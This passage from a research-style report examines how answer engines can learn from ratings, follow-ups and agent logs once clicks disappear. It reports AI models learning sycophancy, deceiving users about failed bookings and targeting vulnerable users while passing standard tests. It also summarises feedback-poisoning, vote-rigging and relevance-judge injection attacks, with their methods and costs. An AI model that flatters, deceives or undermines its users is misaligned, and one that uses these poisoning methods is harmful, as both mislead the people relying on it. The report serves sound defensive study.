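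*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives an AI judge a list of "engagement hooks" to look for. They include cliffhangers, withheld information that the model could have given at once, unfinished topics that give the user a reason to return, and invitations to come back that are unrelated to a task. The judge has to decide whether the tactic goes beyond what the user asked for, which can't be determined by counting closing questions.

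*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from heavy users and found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations in an unusual group, but a reward for conversation length would favor both kinds of message.

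The behavior a model learns depends on the details of the reward. Meta's models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because hearts tended to come at the end of a chat. A reward for continued conversation would push a model to ask more.

### Testing the defenses

The simplest defense is to combine approval with a measure of accuracy and limit the weight on approval. In the hotel example, let *w* be the weight on approval:

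total reward = (1 − w) × accuracy score + w × share of raters who like the answer

The flattering answer has an advantage of 0.04 in approval. If a checker always gives the correct answer 1 and the wrong answer 0, flattery wins only when *w* is above 96%. But suppose the checker misses most errors and gives the wrong answer full marks whenever it does:

| Share of these errors the checker catches | Weight on approval above which flattery wins |
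|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% |

A limit on approval therefore works only as well as the accuracy check used with it. If the check can't detect the error, even a tiny weight on approval favors the wrong answer. Meta's results fit this pattern. With the lower weight on hearts, helpfulness fell less, but goodbyes still almost tripled, presumably because the other rewards did little to discourage them. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they didn't test this.

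Williams and colleagues tested two other defenses. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior hardly declined, although its scores on safety tests improved. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched to a different deception. It stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

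A fixed set of test questions can miss this too. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Even if 2% of a test's questions represented those users and the model treated all of them badly, the average score would fall by only two points. Engineers would have to examine the vulnerable group separately, which requires knowing who is in it.

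Answer engines have some checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program can compare the claim that a booking succeeded with the tool's error message, or a walking time with a map. Such a program would catch the lie about the booking, but not the attempt to talk the user out of booking, which might contain no false statement.

Delayed ratings address the timing problem. In the hotel example, 52 of every 100 raters liked the flattering answer and 48 liked the correct one. If five of the 52 withdrew their like after making the walk, the correct answer would have more likes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't say how it would measure this, and neither of its two accounts reports a result.

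Delaying feedback also has drawbacks. Few people rate an answer when they see it, and fewer would probably return a week later to do so. Return visits are easier to collect, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict than hearts. Waiting also doesn't help with mistakes that users never discover.

Another option is to learn mainly from dislikes. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. On Chai, reward models that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% and 10% respectively, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to prefer its own new answers to ones that users had criticized in WildChat, and its WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.1. Another method, which used praised answers as the good examples,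 lowered the score to 37.9, but some of that drop may be because the praised answers came from older models.

Training a model to avoid answers people dislike can still make it sycophantic, because people also dislike bad news. In the hotel example, 52% of raters gave the correct answer a thumbs-down, compared with 48% for the flattering one, so training on dislikes alone would still favor flattery.

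### Why clickbait was easier to catch

Search engines had a related problem with clickbait, pages whose titles promise more than the text delivers. A ranking model trained on clicks alone would promote these pages. But users who opened one often came straight back, and the log recorded their return. Engineers could also pay an assessor to compare the page with its title, since assessors and users saw the same page.

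A language model also writes the text that users rate, and it can adapt that text to what they have said about themselves. The ranking model could promote existing clickbait, but it couldn't write a more tempting title for each person. An answer that pleased one user may never appear again, so an assessor has to judge it from the log, without knowing everything the user knew.

Citations make some of these answers checkable. An assessor can check a claim that the hotel is a short walk from the venue against the hotel's page or a map, but there is no such source for checking a claim that the traveler's whole plan is excellent.

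## How outsiders can fake each signal

Ratings can teach a model to flatter people even when every rater is sincere. Some people also have reasons to give false feedback. A hotel gains bookings if an answer engine recommends it, and a website gains visitors if the engine cites it. Their competitors gain if the engine drops them. A political operator may want the engine to repeat a false claim about an opponent, and an investor may profit if it reports a market fall that never happened.

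People already pay for fake feedback on other kinds of sites. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020) describes click farms, which sellers hire to click on a product repeatedly so that a shopping site will move it up the page. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a market in which people paid for high ratings on Digg, a site that recommended articles. Google now treats attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results as spam.

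### Fake clicks in ordinary search

Google's Navboost counts past clicks separately by location and type of device, according to notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice. If clicks can raise a page's rank, the page's owner has a reason to fake them.

Marketers have tried to raise pages in Google's results with coordinated clicks, with mixed results. In 2014, a tweet asked people to search Google for a phrase and click one particular result. The page received 228 visits from Google that day, up from 7 the day before, and had risen to first place by the evening. The tweet may also have brought the page new links, according to SparkToro's *Queries & Clicks May Influence Google's Results More Directly Than Previously Suspected*. Dejan Marketing had 100 people search for a keyword and click one of two newly registered sites for two weeks. The sites mostly rose and fell together, and the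 company concluded that clicking on this scale made no significant difference. The tests covered only one page and one pair of sites, so they provide little evidence of how many clicks an attacker would need.

To detect automated traffic, search engines look for behavior that people couldn't or wouldn't produce. In *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic*, Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla (2008) examined about 100 million requests to a popular search engine on one day in August 2007. One account sent 428 requests in four hours from 38 cities. Another searched for the same terms 1,892 times and clicked after 1,874 of those searches. Buehrer and colleagues propose filters based on how many queries arrive in any ten seconds, how regularly they are timed, and whether they arrive in alphabetical order.

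Attackers can avoid these filters by spreading clicks across many computers. Buehrer and colleagues describe a network of more than 100,000 infected computers that clicked on ads, none of which clicked more than 20 items. *SBotMiner* therefore searches for groups of accounts that behave alike, even if each one looks normal. In sampled data from two months, it found 123 million page views linked to bots, or 3.8% of traffic. According to SparkToro, documents leaked from Google in 2024 describe using cookie history, data from logged-in Chrome users and pattern detection to counter click spam.

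In *Intention and Origination*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied two 16-day samples from Bing in 2011, each with more than three billion detected bot queries. The vast majority of these queries led to no click, because the bots were collecting information rather than trying to promote results. Some bots mixed in popular queries such as "facebook.com" to look like ordinary users.

Bots that never click do little harm to a ranking model trained on clicks with inverse propensity weighting, which ignores unclicked results. They could do more harm to an answer engine that rewards good abandonment. A bot that asks a question, saves the answer and leaves produces the same record as a satisfied reader, so the engine would count the visit as a success.

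### What each fake costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates the cost of false votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Apart from a one-time cost of learning to recognize the models, the formula is:

cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of votes × price of a vote)

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of votes divided by the most that one account can cast without being blocked. With no limits or other defenses, one account is enough and votes are nearly free, so the attack costs about $440, almost all of it for recognizing the models. Someone attacking an answer engine wouldn't have to pay for recognition, because users already know which system wrote the answer.

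The researchers simulated attacks using 1.7 million real votes. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 false votes moved a leading model by one place. Raising a model from fifth to first took 3,127 false votes, while raising one from 129th to 125th took 381. The fifth-ranked model already had 47,703 votes, and the 129th-ranked model had 2,443. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also found that hundreds of false votes could be enough to change a model's rank. Both teams worked offline, and the site's operators said in the first paper that they knew of no real attempts.

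The same reasoning suggests how other signals compare. The entries below are judgments, since these experiments measured only votes.

| Signal | Cost of one fake | Accounts needed | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation click | Very low, because a script can follow a link | Many for popular answers, few where honest clicks are rare | Moderate, using timing, location and account history |
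| Follow-up message | Low, because a language model can write it | Possibly few, because a message can supply the false claim | Fairly easy when the message makes a claim that engineers can check |
| Reading time | Almost nothing, because a page can stay open unattended | Many, because engineers average this weak signal over many readers | Hard from duration alone, easier with scrolling and pointer records |
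| Copy event | Very low, because a script can trigger it | Few for answers that people seldom copy | Hard, because honest users also copy and leave |
| Rating | Low, though the engine may require a login | From one to hundreds, depending on the limit per account | Moderate, because an account's ratings form a pattern |

### Planting a false belief with ratings

For an attacker, changing what a model says is harder than moving an item up a list. Earlier attacks often assumed the attacker had special access. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes one such attack, in which a dishonest annotator reverses preference labels so that the trained model writes longer answers.

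In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like any user, could only write prompts and rate the replies. Because the attacker couldn't edit the replies, the prompts had to lead the model to produce a false statement, which the attacker then rated highly. The researchers mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on them.

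They then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, it chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on the type of prompt the attacker had used. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an engineer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

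Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that the false examples all train the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and doesn't counteract them. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, honest votes for the targeted model did make its ranking harder to change. An answer engine's total traffic may therefore matter less than how much honest feedback it has on the attacker's subject.

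The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In tests with up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them false, the model kept giving its original answers about the animal and the news. With 10,000 examples, half of them false, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after the standard 200 examples. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to replace what it knows.

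The training method also mattered. With DPO, the effect was about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below 51%. They tested only models with seven billion parameters and note that commercial systems may have defenses they couldn't examine. They also didn't test a model that reads retrieved documents before answering, and those documents might contradict the false claim.

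### A message can carry the lie itself

A fake follow-up can introduce new information, whereas a fake click can only favor a page the engine has already shown, and a fake rating can only reward text the model has already written. For example, if a user writes, "No, the conference has moved to the Riverside Hotel," the message marks the old answer as wrong and supplies a replacement. An engine that trains on rewritten answers might put the hotel in the new answer and train the model on it.

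One message can therefore replace both the vote and the prompts that Hillel and colleagues' attacker needed. That suggests fewer fakes would be enough, but their experiment used only ratings, so it doesn't show how many messages an attacker would need. The advantage also depends on the training method. If the engine reduces each message to "good" or "bad", the hotel's name never reaches the model and the message has no more effect than a thumbs-down.

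A written correction also gives engineers more to inspect than a click does. They can check whether the conference's website mentions the Riverside Hotel, or notice that thirty new accounts made the same correction in one afternoon. For a click on the hotel's page, they can see only its timing and the account's history.

An attacker can try to evade these checks by using a language model to word the same correction thirty different ways, or by publishing a web page that supports it. Some false complaints also make no factual claim to verify. For example, a competitor might write that the recommended hotel "feels dated", an opinion that an honest guest might share.

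### When the visitor is a program

Some misleading signals come from software doing what its user asked. An AI browsing agent uses a language model to operate a web browser, for example to compare hotels and book one. Its clicks and scrolling go into the same logs as a person's.

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that more than half of Internet traffic is now non-human. Digital Applied (2026) explains that this figure covers requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network. The security company Imperva counted all web traffic, including apps, and put the automated share at 53% for 2025. Because the two figures cover different traffic, they shouldn't be averaged.

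Agents are a small part of this. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to the security company HUMAN (Fortune, 2026). But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that agents still produced only a tiny percentage of the total in 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* counts AI bots more broadly and reports one visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year. All these figures describe visits to websites, and the share of agents among an answer engine's users could be quite different.

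Agents can identify themselves, but many don't. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that every open-source agent it examined had features for avoiding detection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) therefore identifies agents from the timing of their traffic, their network connections and their behavior in the browser.

Behavior seems to be the most useful of these. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. A classifier that used only browser characteristics, such as screen size and fonts, had an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). One that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements scored 0.999. Several agents pasted text instead of typing it, and another typed with about a millisecond between keys. The agents also scrolled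 in jumps. Cloudflare's commercial detector caught one of the seven.

The classifier's near-perfect score applies to agents it had been trained to recognize, which weren't trying to pass as human. One of them, Claude for Chrome, switched from filling in fields directly to pressing keys when the researchers asked it to. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people.

Developers who detect an agent still have to decide what to do with its feedback. An agent that opens a hotel's page may be acting for someone who needs a room, and discarding the visit loses evidence of that need. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's order on Google's search data excludes activity that isn't genuine human traffic or doesn't come from genuine interest. This visit comes from genuine interest but isn't human traffic.

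Keeping the visit also exposes the agent to influence from outsiders. In *The Like Trap* (2026), language models acted as users of a recommendation system that contained 200 planted posts. Most of the models liked the planted posts more often than ordinary ones, and these likes led the system to show the models more extreme stages of the planted sequence. An attacker who can do this doesn't need fake accounts, because the likes come from real users' agents.

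### What the defenses discard

Limiting how many ratings count from each account makes an attack more expensive. Suppose accounts cost $1 each and an attacker needs 200 ratings, as in the main experiment by Hillel and colleagues. The attack then costs $1 with no limit, $40 with a limit of five ratings per account, and $200 with a limit of one. But a limit also discards feedback from the honest users who give the most. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests the median number of queries per user as a possible limit, which would restrict nearly half of honest users. Requiring a login also makes accounts more expensive, though people may behave differently when they aren't anonymous.

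Reputation lets reliable users have more influence. In the system designed by Resnick and Sami, each rating changes a prediction of what another user will like. If that user later rates the item, the system can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse. An account can do only as much damage as the good it has already done, plus a small allowance:

allowance per account = *c* ÷ *n*

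Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and *c* is the total damage it can tolerate. Even if all *n* accounts use their full allowance, the net damage is at most *c*.

This protection also leaves honest newcomers with almost no influence at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows with log(*n* ÷ *c*), and that in the worst case no system with the same protection can do fundamentally better. If *c* is 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand roughly doubles the loss, and a system that must withstand unlimited fakes has to ignore everyone. Reputation would also build slowly on an answer engine. If users rate 0.1% of answers, as at Meta, the average user gives one rating per 1,000 answers read.

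Engineers can require several independent users to agree before the engine acts on a complaint. This delays corrections only briefly for popular questions, but much longer for rare ones. Suppose one in fifty people who see a bad answer complains, and the engine needs three complaints before it acts. If 100 people see the answer each year, the engine gets two complaints a year and takes 18 months to correct it. If ten people see it each year, the correction takes 15 years. An attacker with three accounts can file three complaints in an afternoon, which is enough unless the engine detects that the accounts are linked.

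Relying on agreement also works against people with unusual needs. If most guests like a hotel and one wheelchair user reports that the entrance has steps, a filter that removes unusual ratings may discard the most useful one. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol whose guarantees hold for every group of honest users at once, even when their tastes are incompatible. The protocol was designed for people deciding whether to deal with each other, so an answer engine would have to adapt it.

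Finally, engineers can test each newly trained model on questions kept out of the training data. The test has to include the subject under attack, because general knowledge scores stayed steady in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. Engineers can write such questions for elections, medicines and large companies, but not for every small hotel. They also have to keep the answers current. If the conference does move to the Riverside Hotel, a test with the old venue in its answer key will flag users' accurate corrections as poisoning.

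## Training retrieval without clicks

Follow-ups, copies and ratings are feedback on a finished answer, but training a retriever requires information about which documents suit which queries. Many modern retrievers turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how similar their lists are to the query's. Engineers train them on groups that contain one good passage (the positive) and several worse ones (the negatives), which moves the query's numbers closer to the positive's. Clicks used to show which passages were positives and which were negatives. Without clicks, that information has to come from the answer's sources, a language model, an AI agent's searches or people who agree to give it.

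### Tracing an answer to its sources

Citations are the easiest signal to start with. For each sentence in an answer, a checker determines whether the cited passage supports it. Supporting passages become positive examples for training the retriever.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such citations support the sentences they are attached to. TREC is a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's assessors read answers to 17 long questions and checked the first source cited for each sentence, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Most systems averaged below 0.5, so an engineer who treated every citation as a positive example would collect many wrong labels.

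Rewarding well-supported citations has a drawback too, because an engine can earn a good citation score by saying little. The system with the best citation score, 0.84, covered only 16% of the sub-topics that its answers should have addressed, while the system with the highest coverage, 70%, had a citation score of 0.36.

A citation can also support a false sentence, as when last year's conference page supports a sentence that gives last year's venue as the current one. The engine can cite only what its retriever found, so a good page the retriever missed never becomes a positive example.

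Another method tests whether the answer depended on a passage. The engine writes an answer from all its passages, deletes one, and measures how much less probable the same answer becomes. This goes wrong when passages overlap. Suppose the engine has three passages for a question about the conference venue. A and B both name the right venue, and C describes restaurants. The engine gives the right venue 90% of the time if it has A, B, or both, and 10% of the time if it has neither.

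| Passages the model reads | Chance of the right venue |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% |
| B and C (without A) | 90% |
| A and C (without B) | 90% |
| A and B (without C) | 90% |
| C (without A and B) | 10% |

Removing any single passage changes nothing, so A and B look as useless as C, even though the answer came from them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this problem. To compute it, engineers add the passages one at a time in every possible order and average what each one contributes. A raises the chance by 80 points whenever it comes before B, which happens in half of the orders, so it gets 40 points. B also gets 40, and C gets none. The drawback is that the number of combinations to test doubles with each added passage. Three passages have 2³ = 8 combinations, but the twelve in the trip example have 2¹² = 4,096, so engineers would have to estimate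 the averages from a sample of orders.

Giving the model each passage on its own takes less compute, and A and B would then each score 80 points. But this method undervalues passages that are useful only together. If one page names the conference venue and another gives the venue's address, neither page alone is enough to answer "What is the address of the conference?"

These tests measure a passage's influence, not its quality, and an outdated page may change an answer more than any other. They are more useful when a user has complained. If the user says the venue is wrong, the engine can remove passages until the wrong name disappears, which narrows down which of the sixteen decisions might have caused the error.

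### AI-written relevance labels

A language model can also grade passages directly. The engineer gives it a query, a passage and a grading scale, and repeats this for as many query-passage pairs as the budget allows. Unlike clicks, these grades can cover pages that no user has seen.

TREC tested how well AI grades match human ones. The organizers divided each several-sentence question into sub-topics. A passage got 0 if it was irrelevant, 1 if it was related but answered nothing, 2 if it covered one sub-topic, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. On the 22 questions that NIST's assessors graded, the best AI labeler, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same grade as the assessors 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Another entry matched 32% of the grades, but its kappa was 0.00, meaning it agreed with the assessors no more often than expected by chance.

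Newer models may do better, but a stronger model isn't necessarily a better labeler. GPT-5 agreed with the assessors 29% of the time, less often than GPT-OSS 120B did. Exact agreement is also a strict test, because a 3 in place of a 4 counts as a miss. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 on several collections, and higher agreement with fewer grade categories. The TREC overview doesn't report how often two NIST assessors agreed with each other, which would be the fairest comparison.

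AI labels are much better at comparing whole systems. When five models graded the passages together, they ranked the same two of 46 retrieval systems first and second as the assessors did. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites earlier work in which rankings based on human and AI labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or more (1 means identical rankings). *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (October 2026) reviews similar results and notes that agreement is lower on individual topics. In Brazilian Portuguese, AI labels reproduced the ranking of systems on some measures but not on precision and recall in the top ten.

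Both findings can be true because a system's score averages many labels, so random errors largely cancel out. Training on many labels also averages out random errors, but the retriever will learn any kind of mistake the labeler makes every time.

One such mistake is scoring too high, the subject of *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026). It also appeared in TREC's citation checks, where GPT-OSS 120B gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did. The system with the best citations, for example, got 0.95 instead of 0.84. If the model raised every passage's score equally, the order wouldn't change. The problem is more serious if a page's owner can cause the inflation. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can be fooled into labeling a document as relevant. A hotel could add text to its own page similar to their subtitle, "Best Café near Me; This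 Paper Is Perfectly Relevant".

The method also becomes circular if one model labels both the training and test passages, because a retriever can then improve its score by learning that model's mistakes. Human grades on the test prevent this, but models can influence a test in other ways. At TREC, an automated process wrote the questions from groups of related searches, and two versions of GPT-4.1 drafted the sub-topics, which people then edited. GPT-4.1 was also one of the five graders.

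Even an accurate labeling model can draw only on its training and the text it reads. If a hotel's page says the rooms are quiet, the model may reasonably grade the page as relevant to a search for quiet hotels. Guests who have stayed there may know the rooms are noisy, and their clicks could once have given the engine evidence of that.

### Learning from search agents

A search agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, opens pages and uses what it finds to decide what to search for next. Its log looks much like a person's search log, with queries, results and opened pages. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories*, turned these logs into training data with a method called LRAT:

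1. An agent tries to answer 10,000 questions with known answers, using each of four retrievers.
2. Each search returns ten results with short extracts, and the agent can open any of them in full.
3. A second model compares the agent's final answers with the known ones, and the researchers discard the failed runs.
4. Documents the agent opened become possible positives, and those it left unopened become negatives.
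5. A model reads what the agent wrote after opening each document and drops the documents that didn't help.
6. The remaining positives get more weight if the agent reasoned about them at greater length.

The weight in step 6, before rescaling, is 1 − 2^(−length ÷ median length). A document that prompted reasoning of median length gets 0.5, and one that prompted twice as much gets 0.75. Long reasoning, like a long dwell time, could also mean that a page was confusing, but discarding unhelpful documents first removes some of those cases.

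On a test with known evidence documents, the agent never succeeded without opening at least one of them. During data collection, failed runs averaged about 35 searches and successful ones about 12, but the agent opened fewer documents per search in the failed runs.

Zhou and colleagues argue that unopened documents are reliable negatives, free of position bias. *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026) gives a related reason to trust agent logs. A person may skip a result without seeing it, whereas the retriever puts every result into the agent's context.

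But a result that the agent sees and leaves unopened may still be useful. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 26.7% of its positive examples, the agent opened a document that an earlier search had returned. Under LRAT's rule, many of these documents would have counted as negatives for the earlier search. The researchers had changed the search tool to list earlier results separately, which may have encouraged the agent to go back to them.

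ITER also addresses the problem of duplicate passages. A page can be relevant to a search and still be worthless because the agent has already read it. In the LRAT logs, 54.9% of opened documents appeared again in a later search, usually near the top. From the eighth search on, only about four of every ten results were new. ITER therefore gives the retriever the original question, the agent's current reasoning and its earlier queries, and trains it with three kinds of negatives:

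| Negative | Weight (w) |
|---|---|
| The agent already opened it and found it useful | 3 |
| The agent already opened it and found it useless | 1 |
| The agent never opened it | 0.3 |

For each example, training tries to reduce

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ w × e^(s/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to the positive, s is its similarity to each negative, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. (The full version also uses documents from other examples as negatives.) If there is only one negative and it is as similar to the query as the positive is, the loss is log(1 + w). That is 1.39 for a page the agent has already used and 0.26 for one it never opened, so training lowers the used page's similarity to the query much more strongly.

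The researchers tested the retrievers on two benchmarks, using the agent that had produced the training data. InfoSeek-Eval has 300 questions of the kind used in training, and BrowseComp-Plus has 830 harder ones from a different source. The table gives the percentage the agent answered correctly.

| Retriever | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching, no training) | 77.3 | 31.1 |
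| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B before agent training | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| The same model trained with LRAT | 72.0 | 43.7 |
| The same model trained with ITER | 78.7 | 49.2 |

Training on agent logs clearly improved the Qwen retriever. But on InfoSeek-Eval, LRAT still scored below BM25, a decades-old formula for matching keywords, and ITER beat BM25 by only about four questions. The BrowseComp-Plus result is more impressive because both methods did far better than BM25 on unfamiliar questions. Removing the negatives for pages the agent had already used lowered ITER's BrowseComp-Plus score to 43.5, about the same as LRAT's. ITER also beat LRAT on both tests with each of the five other agents tested.

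### Rewarding the right final answer

LRAT uses the final answer only to decide which runs to keep. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge individual passages. At each search, the agent finishes the task once with each of 20 candidate passages. A passage scores 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A separate language model rates each passage's relevance to the current query from 0 to 100. *Agentic-R* ranks the passages by answer score first and relevance second, then uses the top one as the positive training example if it led to the right answer and scored at least 60 for relevance.

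The researchers then train the agent with the improved retriever, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The improved agent writes better queries, which provide new training data for the retriever. After two rounds, the agent averaged 45.0% on seven sets of factual questions with Agentic-R, compared with 41.8% with the next-best retriever. Training alongside this agent may have given Agentic-R an advantage, but it also led by about two points with two agents trained by other teams. A third round brought no improvement.

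The AI relevance scores helped even when the correct answer was known. In the first round, removing the final-answer check lowered the average from 42.3% to 41.1%, while removing the relevance scores lowered it to 40.6%. One likely reason is that an agent can reach the right answer despite a useless passage, by searching again or using what it already knows, and the final-answer check would still give that passage the highest score.

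### Questions without an answer key

All three methods depend on questions with one known answer, such as "Which station merged with Immaculate Heart Radio in 2017?" Users of an answer engine don't supply the answer with their question. Zhou and colleagues point out that every use of an agent produces a log, so training data could accumulate as click data did. But nearly a quarter of the finished runs in their study (8,137 of 34,619) ended in a wrong answer, and without an answer key, an engine would train on those as well.

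Some questions will never have an answer key. Two travelers can reasonably disagree about which hotel is nicest. Whether a hotel's entrance has steps is a matter of fact, but neither an agent nor an engineer can look it up if nobody has written it down. Answers to questions about news go out of date. The Agentic-R experiments did not face this problem during training because they used a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2018.

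*Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant at Huawei whose catalog is constantly updated. The researchers say these updates make it hard to define a stable reward for reinforcement learning. If someone asks for a birthday cake with a printed photo and gets nothing suitable, the cake may be unavailable, the search may have missed it, or the system may have found it and left it out.

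The researchers started with a model trained on labeled examples, which had an F1 score of 0.763 for the items it displayed. Reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole process lowered the score to 0.699, while separate rewards for finding and selecting items brought it to 0.750. The difference suggests that poor credit assignment caused part of the drop, so the test doesn't show how much the changing catalog contributed. The researchers' own method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds written guidelines for checking current stock, scored 0.781. In a two-week live test, it raised the click-through rate by 3.17%. They could still measure clicks because the assistant displays items that people can choose from.

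### Asking users to correct each step

Under NExT-Search, a proposal by Dai and colleagues, people would supply the missing judgments. In its User Debug Mode, someone planning a trip to SIGIR 2025 could see the engine's sub-queries, delete one about sightseeing and add one about registration fees. They could also remove a page about the 2023 conference from the retrieved documents, limit the search to the organizers' website, and correct the dates and venue in the answer. After each change, the engine would redo every later step.

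These edits would be very useful training data because the user has already identified which step to correct. The old and new sub-queries form a pair for training the model that writes them, and the removed page is a negative example for a specific query.

For people who don't want to make these edits themselves, Dai and colleagues propose a Shadow User Mode, in which a language model with a profile of the user suggests edits for the user to approve. As the simulation of the user improves, the model would increasingly act without approval. The third part of the proposal is a feedback store, where people could sell their corrected searches as templates for others with similar needs.

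Dai and colleagues have only proposed this system. They ran no experiments, citing a lack of public data, and left building it to future work. It is unclear who would use it. Few people even press a rating button, and correcting sub-queries takes minutes of the work that many people use an answer engine to avoid. The most likely users are people for whom a mistake would be serious, such as a lawyer researching a case or someone organizing travel for a large group. Their corrections would be valuable but would provide little information about what makes a good recipe or film.

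Payment might attract more people, including some who care more about the money than about better search. Templates could also lose value quickly. For example, few people would want a plan for SIGIR 2025 after the conference.

Simulating users avoids the shortage of volunteers but can't provide new information about the world. A simulation might pick up a traveler's preference for convenience over low prices and use it to reorder hotels sensibly, but it wouldn't reveal that one hotel had closed its restaurant. Simulated feedback also tends to be tidier than real feedback, as Li and colleagues found with follow-up messages. A user's approval adds some human evidence, but people may approve suggestions without checking them. Four of the NExT-Search researchers later worked on LRAT, which uses feedback from agents and needs no users.

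### Paid assessors and side-by-side votes

Paid assessors can judge a specific passage for a specific question, but they are slow. In 2025, NIST's assessors covered 22 of TREC's 105 questions for the retrieval task, and they had time for only the three highest-priority entries from each team. At that rate, human labels are better for checking a retriever than for training one. *LLMs as Assessors* describes a compromise in which a language model labels the passages it is confident about and people label the rest. This saves money but leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected, so people should also check a random sample of the confident labels.

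Side-by-side votes are cheaper because visitors cast them for free. In Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes, which they treat as personal preferences, not proof that an answer is correct. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time.

The researchers also compared the votes with features of the answers, such as their length, the number of citations and the kinds of sources cited. Users can vote without opening a source. If they favor an answer because it looks well sourced, an engine trained on their votes could learn to add citations whether or not they support the answer. Those votes would be a poor signal for training a retriever, which is meant to find pages that support the answer.

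A vote also compares whole answers, often from different models, so it provides little information about any one document. Engineers could get a signal closer to a click by having the same model write both answers and changing only the retriever, or even a single passage. The votes would then compare the documents indirectly, through the text the model wrote from them. Detecting the effect of a small change in the passages might take thousands of votes.

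### Which signals bring in outside evidence

Language models that grade relevance or simulate users can extend human judgments to millions of documents, but by themselves they only reproduce the underlying model's judgments, including its mistakes. For example, if a conference moved to a different building and the models weren't updated, a grading model could keep giving the old page full marks because its text still answers the question. A simulated user would probably rate it as satisfactory too. Clicks would soon have led a search engine to the page with the new address.

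A traveler who corrects the search, or an assessor who checks the organizers' website, does bring in the new address, and a vote from someone who knew about the move would too. For factual questions with stable answers, agent training is the closest replacement for clicks because it can produce many judgments about individual documents. But the agent's choice of which pages to open is also a model's opinion. The outside evidence comes from the answer key, which someone has to update when the conference moves.

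## What losing clicks costs, and who still has them

Clicks gave search engines free outside evidence. How much an answer engine loses without them depends on how useful that evidence was. US and European authorities have studied its usefulness closely because both want Google to share its click data with competitors.

### How much click data is worth

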